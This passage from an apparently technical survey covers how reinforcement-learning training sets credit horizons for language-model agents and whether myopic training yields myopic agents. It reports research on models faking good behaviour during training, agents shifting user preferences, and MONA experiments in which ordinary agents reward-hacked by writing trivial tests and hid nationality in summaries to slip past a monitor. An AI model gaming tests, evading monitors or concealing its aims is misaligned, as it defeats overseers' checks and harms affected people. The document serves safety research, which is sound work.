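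This accounts for the trend from short caps to long ones, but not for every result. DAPO gained from filtering with a cap of about 20,000 tokens, but Zihe Liu and colleagues saw little benefit at that length. The studies started from different models, and a base model may exceed the cap for different reasons than one that has already learned to reason at length. The conflict at 8,000 tokens is harder to explain. The Skywork and AceReason-Nemotron teams both trained 7-billion-parameter models, had similar shares of responses cut off and tested with 32,000 tokens, yet only one found a benefit. A developer would do better to read a sample of the cut-off responses than to choose a treatment based on the cap alone.

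### Bootstrapping an unfinished response

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies partial-episode bootstrapping to text. Ordinary PPO updates the policy only after the longest response in the batch is finished. The paper's method, T-PPO, pauses generation after 8,000 tokens, updates the policy and then continues the unfinished responses in the next round, up to a maximum of 24,000 tokens.

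When a response is paused, the method assumes that one more token would not change the critic's estimate. This makes the last one-step error zero, as in the time-limit correction that Andrychowicz and colleagues used for robots. Earlier tokens get the usual GAE estimate. With λ = 0.95, the pause directly affects only the tokens just before it, and the method can exclude some of those tokens from the policy update. The critic trains only on finished responses and their actual rewards, so its estimates never enter its targets.

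T-PPO scored 62% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 60% for VAPO from the same base model, and matched PPO with 20,000-token responses in 60% less time. Reasoning in the first 8,000 tokens can therefore get credit for an answer that comes much later, if the critic can predict that answer. Responses that reach the 24,000-token maximum still need a separate rule.

### Credit across an agent's turns

A language model that uses tools writes a message or command, receives the result and writes again, often for dozens of turns before anyone scores the work. The simplest approach extends GRPO to the whole sequence. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a common version that copies the final reward to every turn before calculating the mean and standard deviation. Suppose one attempt succeeds in two turns and another fails after eight. The mean is 0.2 and the advantages are +2 and −0.5, whereas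 counting each attempt once would give +1 and −1. Every token in an attempt still gets the same advantage, so training makes a useful search in a failed attempt less likely, along with the mistake that ruined it.

In this version, the horizon is the whole sequence of turns that shares the reward, so an agent can learn to use its first turn for preparation that helps in its fortieth. Most of the 2026 work on turns keeps this horizon and tries to assign credit to individual turns more accurately.

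One way to carry credit across many turns is to treat each turn as a single step. *T2SPO* (2026) includes a version with a critic, which applies GAE to turns and follows the usual rules for termination and truncation. If an agent takes 20 turns of 1,000 tokens, a reward 20 turns away keeps a direct weight of 36% at λ = 0.95 and γ = 1. Over 20,000 single tokens, the same λ would reduce that weight to almost zero. The critic in *VETTA* (2026) has one output for the value of complete responses, which can carry credit between turns, and another for individual tokens, which distinguishes choices within a turn.

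Discounting can also apply per turn. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) gives each turn its own reward, adds the final outcome only at the last turn, and uses a discounted sum to pass that outcome back to earlier turns. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, a turn ten turns before the last would get 35% of the final reward. This limits the horizon more gradually than GRPO does, and it makes γ part of the objective again.

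*RTPO* (2026) avoids both a critic and a discount by branching. It returns to the state before a given turn, samples several alternatives and continues each one to the end of the task, so credit for the turn extends that far. If three of four branches succeed, the mean reward is 0.75, so the successful turns get +0.25 and the failed one gets −0.75. Earlier events cannot affect the comparison because all the branches share them. Luck and mistakes after the branch still can, and the extra continuations take computing time.

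Other methods use a score for every turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes several that take such scores from another language model acting as a judge. A per-turn score can shorten the horizon if nothing passes later results back to earlier turns. *TCPO* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is how to turn a verifier's scores into credit for what each turn contributed. If the verifier rates the work 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6 after three turns, the third turn added nothing, although its score is as high as the second's. But crediting only the immediate change would also give nothing to a turn of preparation that raises the score two turns later. (Some safety proposals restrict credit in this way on purpose, with an overseer approving each step.)

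### Context resets

Long tasks can exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Many agents handle this by compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Compaction splits one task into several training samples, and the boundaries between them don't mark the end of the task.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, train the model to write the summaries as well as do the work. Their agent can reset up to three times, each time keeping the summary and normally its last two turns. All segments get the final reward, so a summary earns credit if it helps the agent succeed later. Omissions from the summary can matter a great deal. When they changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

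A simple implementation would place the final reward at the end of every segment. An action in the first segment would then seem close to an outcome that came tens of thousands of tokens later. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each segment's advantages by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of trained tokens in all later segments.

They use γ = 1 and VAPO's length-dependent λ, but with α = 1.5, so the window is longer than the response. For three segments of 20,000 tokens, with *l* = 60,000, the factors are 0.64, 0.80 and 1. With a fixed λ of 0.95, the first two would be effectively zero, so the correction would cut off everything before the last reset.

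Li and colleagues acknowledge that this only approximates GAE over the whole task. The factor shrinks all of a segment's one-step errors, including those that reflect events within the segment. An exact calculation would pass errors back from each segment to the one before it, so the segments could not be processed in parallel. The full method raised the success rate of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, by 6.6 points to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with the untrained model using compaction. The correction's share of that gain is unclear. The developers of GLM-5.2 also used CompactionRL in training.

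*Traverse* (2026), which trains agents for web search, sets a much closer boundary, updating the model only on the segment after the last reset. One reason is that an agent may succeed because the last summary dropped misleading evidence, in which case the earlier segments shouldn't be credited. Another is that an attempt with many resets would otherwise supply more training samples than an attempt with none.

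In the pay-now example, suppose the agent pays in the first segment and receives the reward in the last. GRPO with a shared final reward gives the payment full credit, CompactionRL gives it reduced credit, and Traverse gives it none. The model can still improve at early search under Traverse, because all segments share parameters and what it learns in final segments may carry over. But no update credits a particular early search for the answer it made possible.

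*RECAP* (2026) keeps the shared reward, which ties each summary to the end of the task, and adds a separate signal for each compaction as evidence of that summary's own effect. It argues that success or failure at the end is weak evidence about any single summary, because many other decisions also affect the outcome.

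## Does short-horizon training guarantee a short-sighted agent?

Most designers shorten an agent's horizon to reduce noise or save computing time, and they regard the lost foresight as a drawback. Some AI safety researchers instead want agents to be short-sighted, or myopic, because many of the behaviours they worry about sacrifice reward now for more later. For example, a model that hides its real aims during training makes this trade, so an agent that never makes it should have no reason to deceive. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an AI alignment forum, starts from this hope and lists ways it can fail. It also describes an agent whose job is to imitate a human. If that agent looked ahead, it might give the human a simple plan now, because a human following a simple plan is easier to imitate later.

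An agent can also increase its later reward by changing what users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) argues that agents trained with current alignment techniques have an incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. It examines the choice of optimization horizon as one way to avoid this.

Seizing power also takes time. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a model that cares only about reward on a short episode is unlikely to be able to disempower anyone before the reward arrives. Such a model should also be easier to catch. If developers truthfully offer it a high reward for misbehaving, it should accept, because it does not care that they will retrain it afterwards.

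A myopic model, which cares only about what developers can verify soon, has little reason to work hard on a question that resolves in ten years. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes working around this by having the model predict its own next prediction and rewarding it along the way.

### The argument and its premises

Myopic training gives an action no credit for what happens after a set point. A myopic agent does not act for the sake of results after that point. The argument from one to the other needs four premises:

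1. The code implements the horizon that the designer configured.
2. No update carries credit across the boundary.
3. No outer selection process, such as hyperparameter tuning, carries credit across it either.
4. A policy that never earned reward for later results will not pursue them.

A designer can test premises 1 to 3, which are about the training run, and can often make them true. Premise 4 is about how learning generalizes, and no setting in the code guarantees it. *Open Problems with Myopia* likewise distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and says that the training is not sufficient for the cognition.

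*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that the argument tends to conflate. The intuitive episode is the natural-seeming unit that the designer rewards and calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively penalizes the model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because no update could have depended on anything after training ended. Premises 1 to 3 together amount to the claim that the incentivized episode ends where the intuitive one does.

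### Whether the code has the boundary its designer thinks it has

The flag and reset errors in common software violate premise 1, but most of them shorten the horizon, so they don't weaken the case for myopia. Bootstrapping from the first state of the next episode, however, can lengthen it. Suppose the designer wants no credit to pass across a time limit, and the last action before the limit gives a reward of −1 but raises the value of the next episode's first state by 2. The target should be −1. If the code adds the next episode's value at γ = 0.99, the target becomes −1 + 0.99 × 2 = 0.98, and the agent learns to give up reward now to improve the next episode.

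This can only happen if something the agent changed survives the reset, such as a file, a stored memory or a user's opinion. If the reset wipes everything, the added value is the same whatever the agent did. With γ = 0, the error has no effect because the code multiplies the next value by zero.

For language-model agents, it is often unclear which boundary matters. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task and a session as one continuous period of interaction. A session can contain many episodes, and an episode can span several sessions if the system saves its state between them. Closing the chat window therefore may not end the horizon.

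Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one. Under this definition, if a model gets a separate reward for checking its own work, the check starts a new episode in the middle of the transcript. If developers score the combined output of several transcripts, those transcripts form one episode.

If developers edit an episode's reward after discovering a mistake, a model may learn to care about whether anyone ever edits that number. Carlsmith notes that protecting a number in a database is a goal with no end date, and that it would give the model a reason to gain and keep power.

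The best reply to these objections is that a designer can test for the problems by placing a reward just beyond the intended boundary and checking whether any target before the boundary changes. The counting task exposed RLlib's error in much the same way.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Even correct code can let an action get credit for rewards beyond the training horizon. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a very small test for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. At every step the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

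| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so this is the pay-now offer at half scale with a one-step delay. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperation is worthwhile for any γ above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a myopic agent should defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

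They distinguish hidden incentives from absent ones. The incentive to cooperate is always present, because cooperating would raise total reward, but it is hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Myopic training hides incentives without removing them, so changing the learning algorithm can reveal them even if the reward stays the same.

The policy in this test has one parameter, which sets the probability of defecting, and does not observe its previous action. The basic learner is REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, which uses the observed return where other methods use an advantage estimate. At γ = 0 that return is the immediate reward. If the agent defects with probability *q*, the average update pushes the parameter towards defection in proportion to q(1 − q)/2, which is positive for every *q* between 0 and 1. REINFORCE almost always learned to defect, as intended.

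Carlsmith raises a doubt about this result using a similar dilemma, in which an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Algorithms often strengthen an action according to how far the reward exceeded expectations. An agent that cooperated yesterday starts today in a good position and does better than expected, so training might strengthen whatever policy got it there. He says he is unsure how this works out.

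In Krueger and colleagues' example, the update favors defection on average. If both previous actions and both current actions are equally likely, the expected reward is −1/4. After a cooperative step, cooperating again beats that expectation by 1/4, so the update strengthens cooperation, but defecting beats it by 3/4. After a defection, cooperating falls short by 3/4 and defecting by 1/4. Defection is therefore 1/2 ahead in both situations. Because the policy chooses each action independently of the previous one, good starts coincide with cooperation no more often than with defection, and their benefit cancels out on average.

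### How Q-learning came to cooperate

Q-learning can fail the same test. Here the learner keeps one estimate per action. With γ = 0, each estimate is the average immediate reward that the action has earned so far. The agent picks the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and picks at random the other 10%.

No later reward appears anywhere in these averages, so the learner looks safely myopic. But the averages depend on which previous action each choice tended to follow. Suppose the same action follows itself with probability *p*. Then

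Q(defect) = p × (−1/2) + (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1/2 − p

Q(cooperate) = p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = p − 1

At p = 1/2, the estimate is 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the agent defects. At p = 3/4, both estimates are −1/4. Above p = 3/4, cooperating has the higher estimate.

A fixed policy cannot create the required correlation. If the agent cooperates at random on 95% of steps, then 95% of its cooperative steps follow cooperation, but only 5% of its defections follow defection. The estimate for defecting exceeds the estimate for cooperating by 3/2 minus the sum of these two proportions. Under any fixed policy the proportions sum to 1, so defection leads by 1/2.

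Pooling data across changes of policy breaks this rule. Suppose the agent spends a long stretch favouring cooperation and an equally long stretch favouring defection, each time taking the other action on 5% of steps. In the pooled data, about 90.5% of cooperative steps follow cooperation, and the same share of defections follow defection. The average reward is −0.095 for cooperating and −0.405 for defecting, a ranking that neither stretch alone would give. The learner attributes the benefit of having cooperated earlier to cooperating now.

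The agent then tends to stay near this state. While it cooperates, its occasional random defections follow cooperation and earn 1/2 each, so the estimate for defecting rises. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting, starts earning −1/2, and the estimate falls. In the cooperative runs, Krueger and colleagues report that both estimates stayed around −0.07. By the formulas above, 93% of cooperative steps therefore followed cooperation and 57% of defections followed defection, which is possible only if the agent cooperates on about 86% of steps. This matches the reported rate of 80% to 90%.

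Cooperation persisted in three of the five runs in the paper's main text and in 10 of the 30 runs in the appendix. In some runs it was still present after 50,000 steps, although nobody has proved that it is permanent. The researchers made the first state cooperative and gave each agent one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2. Without this kind of favourable start, the agent always learned to defect.

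The experiment therefore shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is not evidence that Q-learning usually acts on a longer horizon than its discount factor sets. The failure also requires a hidden state. If the agent could observe its previous action, it would keep separate estimates for the two rows of the payoff table, and defection would score 1/2 more in each. In larger systems, the agent often cannot observe something that its past behaviour changed, such as a user's mood, and a replay buffer similarly pools data from many old policies.

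### Credit that travels by other routes

A designer can also draw the episode boundary in the wrong place, for example by treating each token as an episode because a language model's basic training scores each next-token prediction separately. When the model predicts a later token, it uses internal results it computed at earlier positions, and training on an error in that prediction adjusts those earlier computations too. Training therefore rewards the model for preparing for later tokens. Carlsmith uses this case to warn against assuming that the incentivized episode is whatever the designer calls an episode.

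Carlsmith says that training on forecasts is another way to produce a long-horizon optimizer with short episodes. Suppose a model acts at time 1, a supervisor predicts at time 2 how many gold coins the action will have produced by time 5, and training updates the model on that prediction at time 3. If the prediction is perfect, the update is the same as if training had waited to count the coins. Carlsmith chooses to exclude such cases from his definition, which counts only consequences that have already happened.

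For premise 2 the exclusion is a matter of wording, because the credit gets across either way. A critic's value estimate at a cutoff is a forecast of this kind, which is why partial-episode bootstrapping could teach a robot not to dive at the time limit. A designer who wants a hard boundary has to remove both the later rewards and every learned or human estimate of them. (MONA, a method that makes training myopic, keeps a human forecast on purpose.)

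### Selection outside the updates

Population-based training (PBT) trains many agents in parallel and tunes their settings automatically. Every T steps, it overwrites the worst 20% of agents with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters and settings, and then randomly changes the settings. Krueger and colleagues applied PBT to the same REINFORCE agents with γ = 0, tuned only the learning rate, and ranked agents by their reward on the last step of each T-step interval.

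Agents in large populations with short intervals often learned to cooperate. The ranking counted only one step's reward, so its horizon was as short as that of the agents' own objective. Selection between agents still favored habitual cooperation, even though each update within an agent rewards only the single act. A habitual cooperator reaches the last step having just cooperated and earns 0, while a habitual defector reaches it having just defected and earns −1/2.

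More surprisingly, the effect appeared even with T = 1, when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so PBT replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. At the next step the copy also earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. By the third step both defectors have defected on the previous step, so they each earn −1/2, less than the three cooperators, and PBT starts to replace them. A few steps later all five agents are cooperating again.

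Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms and isolate each with a control experiment. The first is optimization over a longer stretch of time. When they replaced PBT with an outer learner that maximized total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. The second is the correlation between an agent's present policy and its past behaviour, which Q-learning exploits without an outer loop.

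A second test shows that the problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. A model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the squared error immediately and reduces the error later. With ordinary training, the model learned to predict 0. With PBT added, it often learned to predict above 0.5.

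How far this applies to everyday tuning depends on what the tuner can change. Krueger and colleagues note that PBT has more control than most tuning methods because it copies parameters and selects many times within one run. A search that picks a learning rate for fresh runs can favour far-sighted agents only if some learning rate tends to produce them. But if the search also tunes γ and scores agents by undiscounted return, as in the robot study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, it can choose a longer horizon directly.

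Carlsmith gives the example of 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which a developer keeps the agent that did best in the final game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to improve the last one would have an advantage. He expects this selection pressure to be much weaker than gradient descent. The arithmetic supports this, since choosing one agent out of 1,000 conveys at most about 10 bits of information, while gradient updates draw on every game. He also mentions that researchers keep the algorithms that work best, which creates an outer loop that nobody can switch off, but he considers its effect weak enough to ignore.

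### Context swapping and where it failed

Krueger and colleagues tried to restore premise 3 with a method they call context swapping, which rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment so that each agent acts once and then moves on. The benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to whichever agent arrives next. This raises a competitor's score, so the selection step no longer favours cooperators.

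In both small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen in ordinary training, and no Q-learning agent settled into cooperation. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, in which ten types of user choose among ten types of article. Showing users an article increases their interest in similar ones, and users who like what they see come back more often. A small neural network learns to predict which article each user will click. It can become more accurate either by getting better at prediction or by making the users more predictable.

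Population-based training (PBT), with 20 recommenders ranked on accuracy every 10 steps, raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. Users' interests and the mix of user types also shifted faster, and interests shifted further overall. Some of that would be expected from any better recommender, so it is more informative to compare recommenders with equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, PBT recommenders caused more change than ordinary ones with the same accuracy, but at low accuracy they caused less. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive to change users.

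Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes under PBT, and without PBT it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this setting because the copies of the environment diverge. One copy's users may come to like sports while another's come to like politics, so a recommender that rotates between them faces a different task each time. But in the prisoner's dilemma, every copy has the same two states and the same best action. The method's unsuitability for diverging copies is a serious limitation, since a system that influences people will usually make its copies diverge.

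The simulation is a toy in which the users are designed to change, and the paper presents it as a model of how the problem could arise, not as a measurement of any real service. It still shows that a developer who fully satisfies premises 1 and 2 can end up with an agent that isn't myopic by adding a standard tuning method.

### From myopic training to a myopic agent

If premises 1 to 3 all hold, training penalizes the agent neither for ignoring later results nor for caring about them, unless caring reduces its reward within the episode.

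Carlsmith's example is a model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. It could learn the goal "get coins in the next ten minutes" or the goal "get coins over all time". When the same actions serve both goals, they earn the same reward, so training favors neither goal. The goals call for different actions only when the model must choose between a coin now and more coins later. If training contains few such choices, which goal the model learns depends on other factors, such as which is simpler for the network to represent.

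A limit on when reward counts also constrains an agent only if its goal is reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a forum post about policy gradient methods, uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. An agent that earned its rewards by getting pizza may instead have learned to want pizza, and that goal has no built-in limit at the end of the episode.

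Carlsmith argues that goals do not have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and still care about the solution in the sixth minute. Making it indifferent after the deadline would take extra work.

He adds that models may not measure time as their designers do. Training may teach a model to finish a task within 100 clicks, but this doesn't limit calendar time, and the effects of one click can last for years. He thinks this mismatch makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely. However, some natural goals have no horizon. For example, a model may aim to answer honestly regardless of the consequences.

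Human evolution is the usual example of short-horizon training producing long-term goals. Natural selection has never favoured anyone for effects a trillion years ahead, yet some people try to influence the very distant future, often after reflecting on a mix of shorter-term desires. Carlsmith accepts this as proof that such goals can arise but doubts that it is much evidence about what to expect from AI. Many people never reflect in this way, and many who do still choose short-term goals.

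The main argument against training producing long-range goals is that they waste effort. If the maths model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it earns less reward, and training weakens the tendency. Developers can also offer the model a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it not to wait. This closes the gap in the coin example by adding the cases in which the two goals lead to different choices.

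Carlsmith sees two limits to this remedy. Training may fail to remove a goal that wastes only a little reward. More importantly, the remedy works only while the model lacks situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how its training works. A model that already has a long-range goal and understands the test may take the coins now so that training does not change its goal. It then behaves like a truly myopic model on every training example.

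Training might even create a long-range goal, because a model that behaves well as a strategy for reaching such a goal earns high reward. Carlsmith is more doubtful about this. Gradient descent changes a model through tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the reward. Extending a model's curiosity from one hour to two probably would not make it start scheming, so there may be no path of small improvements that leads to a long-range goal. He compares this to turning someone who wants to spend time with family into a person devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting a few synapses. But he does not rule it out, because people have poor intuitions about what small steps can reach in a space with billions of dimensions, and similar reasoning once made the evolution of eyes seem impossible.

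Longer training episodes do not change the basic argument, because even a month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the next century. Carlsmith still expects longer episodes to make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model will have had more practice thinking about distant consequences, though he calls part of this intuition hazy.

Redwood Research adds an argument on each side. A model that reasons "seek reward now because it serves my long-term goal" doesn't need the appeal to a long-term goal to do well in training, so that step may disappear, leaving a model that just seeks reward. But if a mostly short-sighted model retains even a weak long-term goal, that goal may become dominant when the model reflects on its values, because the model's short-term goals give it little reason to preserve those short-term goals.

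An agent may also be more short-sighted than its training. When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is usual for language models, every action in the episode has the same undiscounted return. A model that cares only about the return on its current action then behaves exactly like one that cares about the whole episode, so training cannot distinguish these motives either.

Far-sighted behaviour can also appear without the model itself acquiring a far-sighted goal. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that collects stamps and earns a reward at the end of each day for that day's stamps. If the AI is a language model, it may lapse into simulating a character, such as an entrepreneur, who would make long-range plans.

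None of these arguments gives a probability, but they indicate that premise 4 is most plausible for a model that understands little about its own training and whose training included many choices between results inside and outside the boundary.

### Short-sighted motives that lead to far-sighted actions

*Open Problems with Myopia* considers whether an agent that cares only about its present reward will necessarily act short-sightedly. In its example, pressing a button adds 1 to the agent's reward in this episode and subtracts 10 in the next, so a myopic agent should press it.

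But the agent might reason that its predecessor was nearly identical and so probably made the same choice. If the agent presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, leaving the agent with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it probably gets 0. Refraining looks better by 9, counting only the present episode. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning superrational. The same correlation led the Q-learning agents to cooperate, though they absorbed it from pooled averages rather than by reasoning about it.

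Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past that step expects to lose more than the 1 it gains, so it doesn't press the button. Similarly, a model that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively in both.

A commenter on the post gives a partial reply to the superrational argument. However persuasive that argument may be, plain policy gradient training pushes agents to defect against their past selves, as the REINFORCE calculation shows. The commenter says the same holds for similar puzzles, but only if training includes suitable dilemmas. The commenter still worries about agents that are unsure where they are, because training may put little or no pressure on that kind of reasoning.

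The post also distinguishes myopia from safety. An agent could have the myopic goal "do not press the button", and any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. Proving that an agent is short-sighted would not show what its goal is.

### Experiments on short training and longer tasks

Some recent experiments train agents on short tasks and test them on longer ones, but they mostly measure ability, not goals. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on workflows of one length at a time. After training on the shortest workflows, labelled H4, the model completed every H4 test task. The version tested on longer workflows completed only 5 of 20 tasks at H8 and none of 20 at H16. A model of the same size trained directly on H16 workflows completed 17 of 20. The short-trained model's failures don't show whether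 its goal was short-range, because an agent that lacks the skill will fail whatever its goal is.

Success at reaching distant goals would be equally ambiguous evidence of foresight. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* links generalization from nearby goals to distant ones with planning invariance, meaning that a policy does about as well when given only the final goal as when given a series of waypoints. But the tests supplied the distant goal, so they show that training on nearby goals can produce long-range competence, not that the agent would choose a distant goal for itself. The robot that hopped for a million steps is similarly weak evidence of foresight.

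Persistence is a little closer to an aim. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared command-line agents trained on example runs with different maximum lengths, from 4K to 16K. The 4K agents gave up too early, and the 16K agents carried on too long. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, while the 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8 and its runs were 78% longer on average. On a web-scraping task, the 16K agent often had a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting flaw.

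In that study, agents trained on longer examples kept going for longer, which is mild evidence for premise 4. But an agent can learn to stop early by imitation without being indifferent to what happens after it stops.

A direct test would put the payment of the pay-now example inside a training episode and the later reward outside it, then check whether the trained agent pays. The prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues has this form. However, its policy is a single number, which can encode a habit but not a goal that might generalize. Running the test on a language model trained only on short tasks, but capable enough to understand the offer, would bear on premise 4 itself. Researchers would also have to rule out the possibility that the model recognizes the test and declines for strategic reasons.

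## Training methods that enforce a short horizon

Two training methods are designed to enforce a short horizon. MONA cuts off the return after every step and has an overseer judge in advance how much that step is worth for the future. The boxed myopic agent can plan over a whole episode, but it runs in a room that stays sealed until the episode ends.

### An overseer's forecast in place of later rewards

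Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an exploit requires at least two steps. MONA does not target single-step exploits, such as a flattering answer that wins a high rating.

Ordinary training pushes the action at step *t* towards the largest expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

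MONA replaces this with

rₜ + approval(sₜ, aₜ)

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model, but must judge the action without observing what it leads to.

In the pay-now example, an overseer who sees the point of the payment gives it an approval of 2. Paying then scores −1 + 2 = 1, and the agent learns to pay. If the overseer sees no point in it and gives 0, paying scores −1 and the agent learns to decline, however reliably the later reward arrives. Similarly, the first step of a multi-step exploit earns nothing unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

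The MONA target has the same form as the one-step target r + γV(s′), with the overseer's approval replacing the critic's estimate. The critic learns its estimate from the rewards the agent received, including those an exploit produced, whereas the approval is the overseer's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy for the environment's reward, MONA finds that policy. But when the environment rewards an exploit, the best policy includes the exploit, and an overseer who gave this approval would recommend it. The overseer therefore has to judge by what the designer wants.

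*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* uses causal diagrams to compare agents' incentives. An ordinary agent can gain by controlling any later state or reward, whereas a MONA agent can gain only by controlling the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent still has a reason to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Three tests against ordinary training

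Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. Both methods received the same reward at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem, writes ten test cases and then writes the code. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's reward is the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The prompt described the model as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. The experiment used 649 training problems and ten runs per method.

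After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged, which reduced its penalty by 0.016 because the code was eight characters shorter than code that sorts. The MONA agent sorted the list. Ordinary agents earned more training reward, but MONA agents did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Under MONA, ten copies of one correct test earn no more than ten varied tests, because easy tests increase reward only at the coding step, and MONA doesn't credit that reward to the test-writing step.

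In the second task, the model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the summary alone. A monitor penalizes references to nationality. The data are deliberately biased so that the right answer matches the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality every time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

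Over five runs per method, the MONA agents reached about 0.4 and the ordinary agents exceeded that, although the monitor found almost nothing in either. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agents' reward fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not. The ordinary agents were hiding nationality in the tone of the summary. They praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio" of a Welsh applicant with $355 a year to spare, but warned of "very little disposable income" for an otherwise identical English applicant.

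To test whether this exploit needed both steps, the researchers gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and had it make the decision. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the slanted summary was enough by itself. Later, the agent did better than the copy, which suggests that training had adapted the agent's two steps to each other.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole gives a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can earn the reward twice. The approval came from the value function of a policy that puts in one box and stops. With an accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent also put in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera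 from more starting positions.

With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, the agent still performed well without the exploit at some horizon. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it blocked the camera less than with very noisy approval. Longer horizons were safe when blocking the camera took two or three boxes, but outside a toy problem, a designer would not know how many steps the exploit takes.

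Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO, using ten runs per method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their published data. The ordinary agents used the exploit 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agents never used it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

To test whether MONA succeeded only because its agents never found the exploit, Farquhar and colleagues started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This is the best evidence that the method changes what training rewards, as well as what the agent tries. They plot the best of three runs by observed reward, which favours the exploit, and the other two runs looked similar.

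### How outcome-based approval restores the long horizon

If an overseer improves its forecasts by trying each action and observing the result, its approval can bring later rewards back into an earlier step's target, as a critic would. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. Although the agent was still optimizing a single step, it learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would use nationality.

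They rank ways of constructing the approval from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer considers whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be when the agent continues.
3. A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes that prediction.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward.
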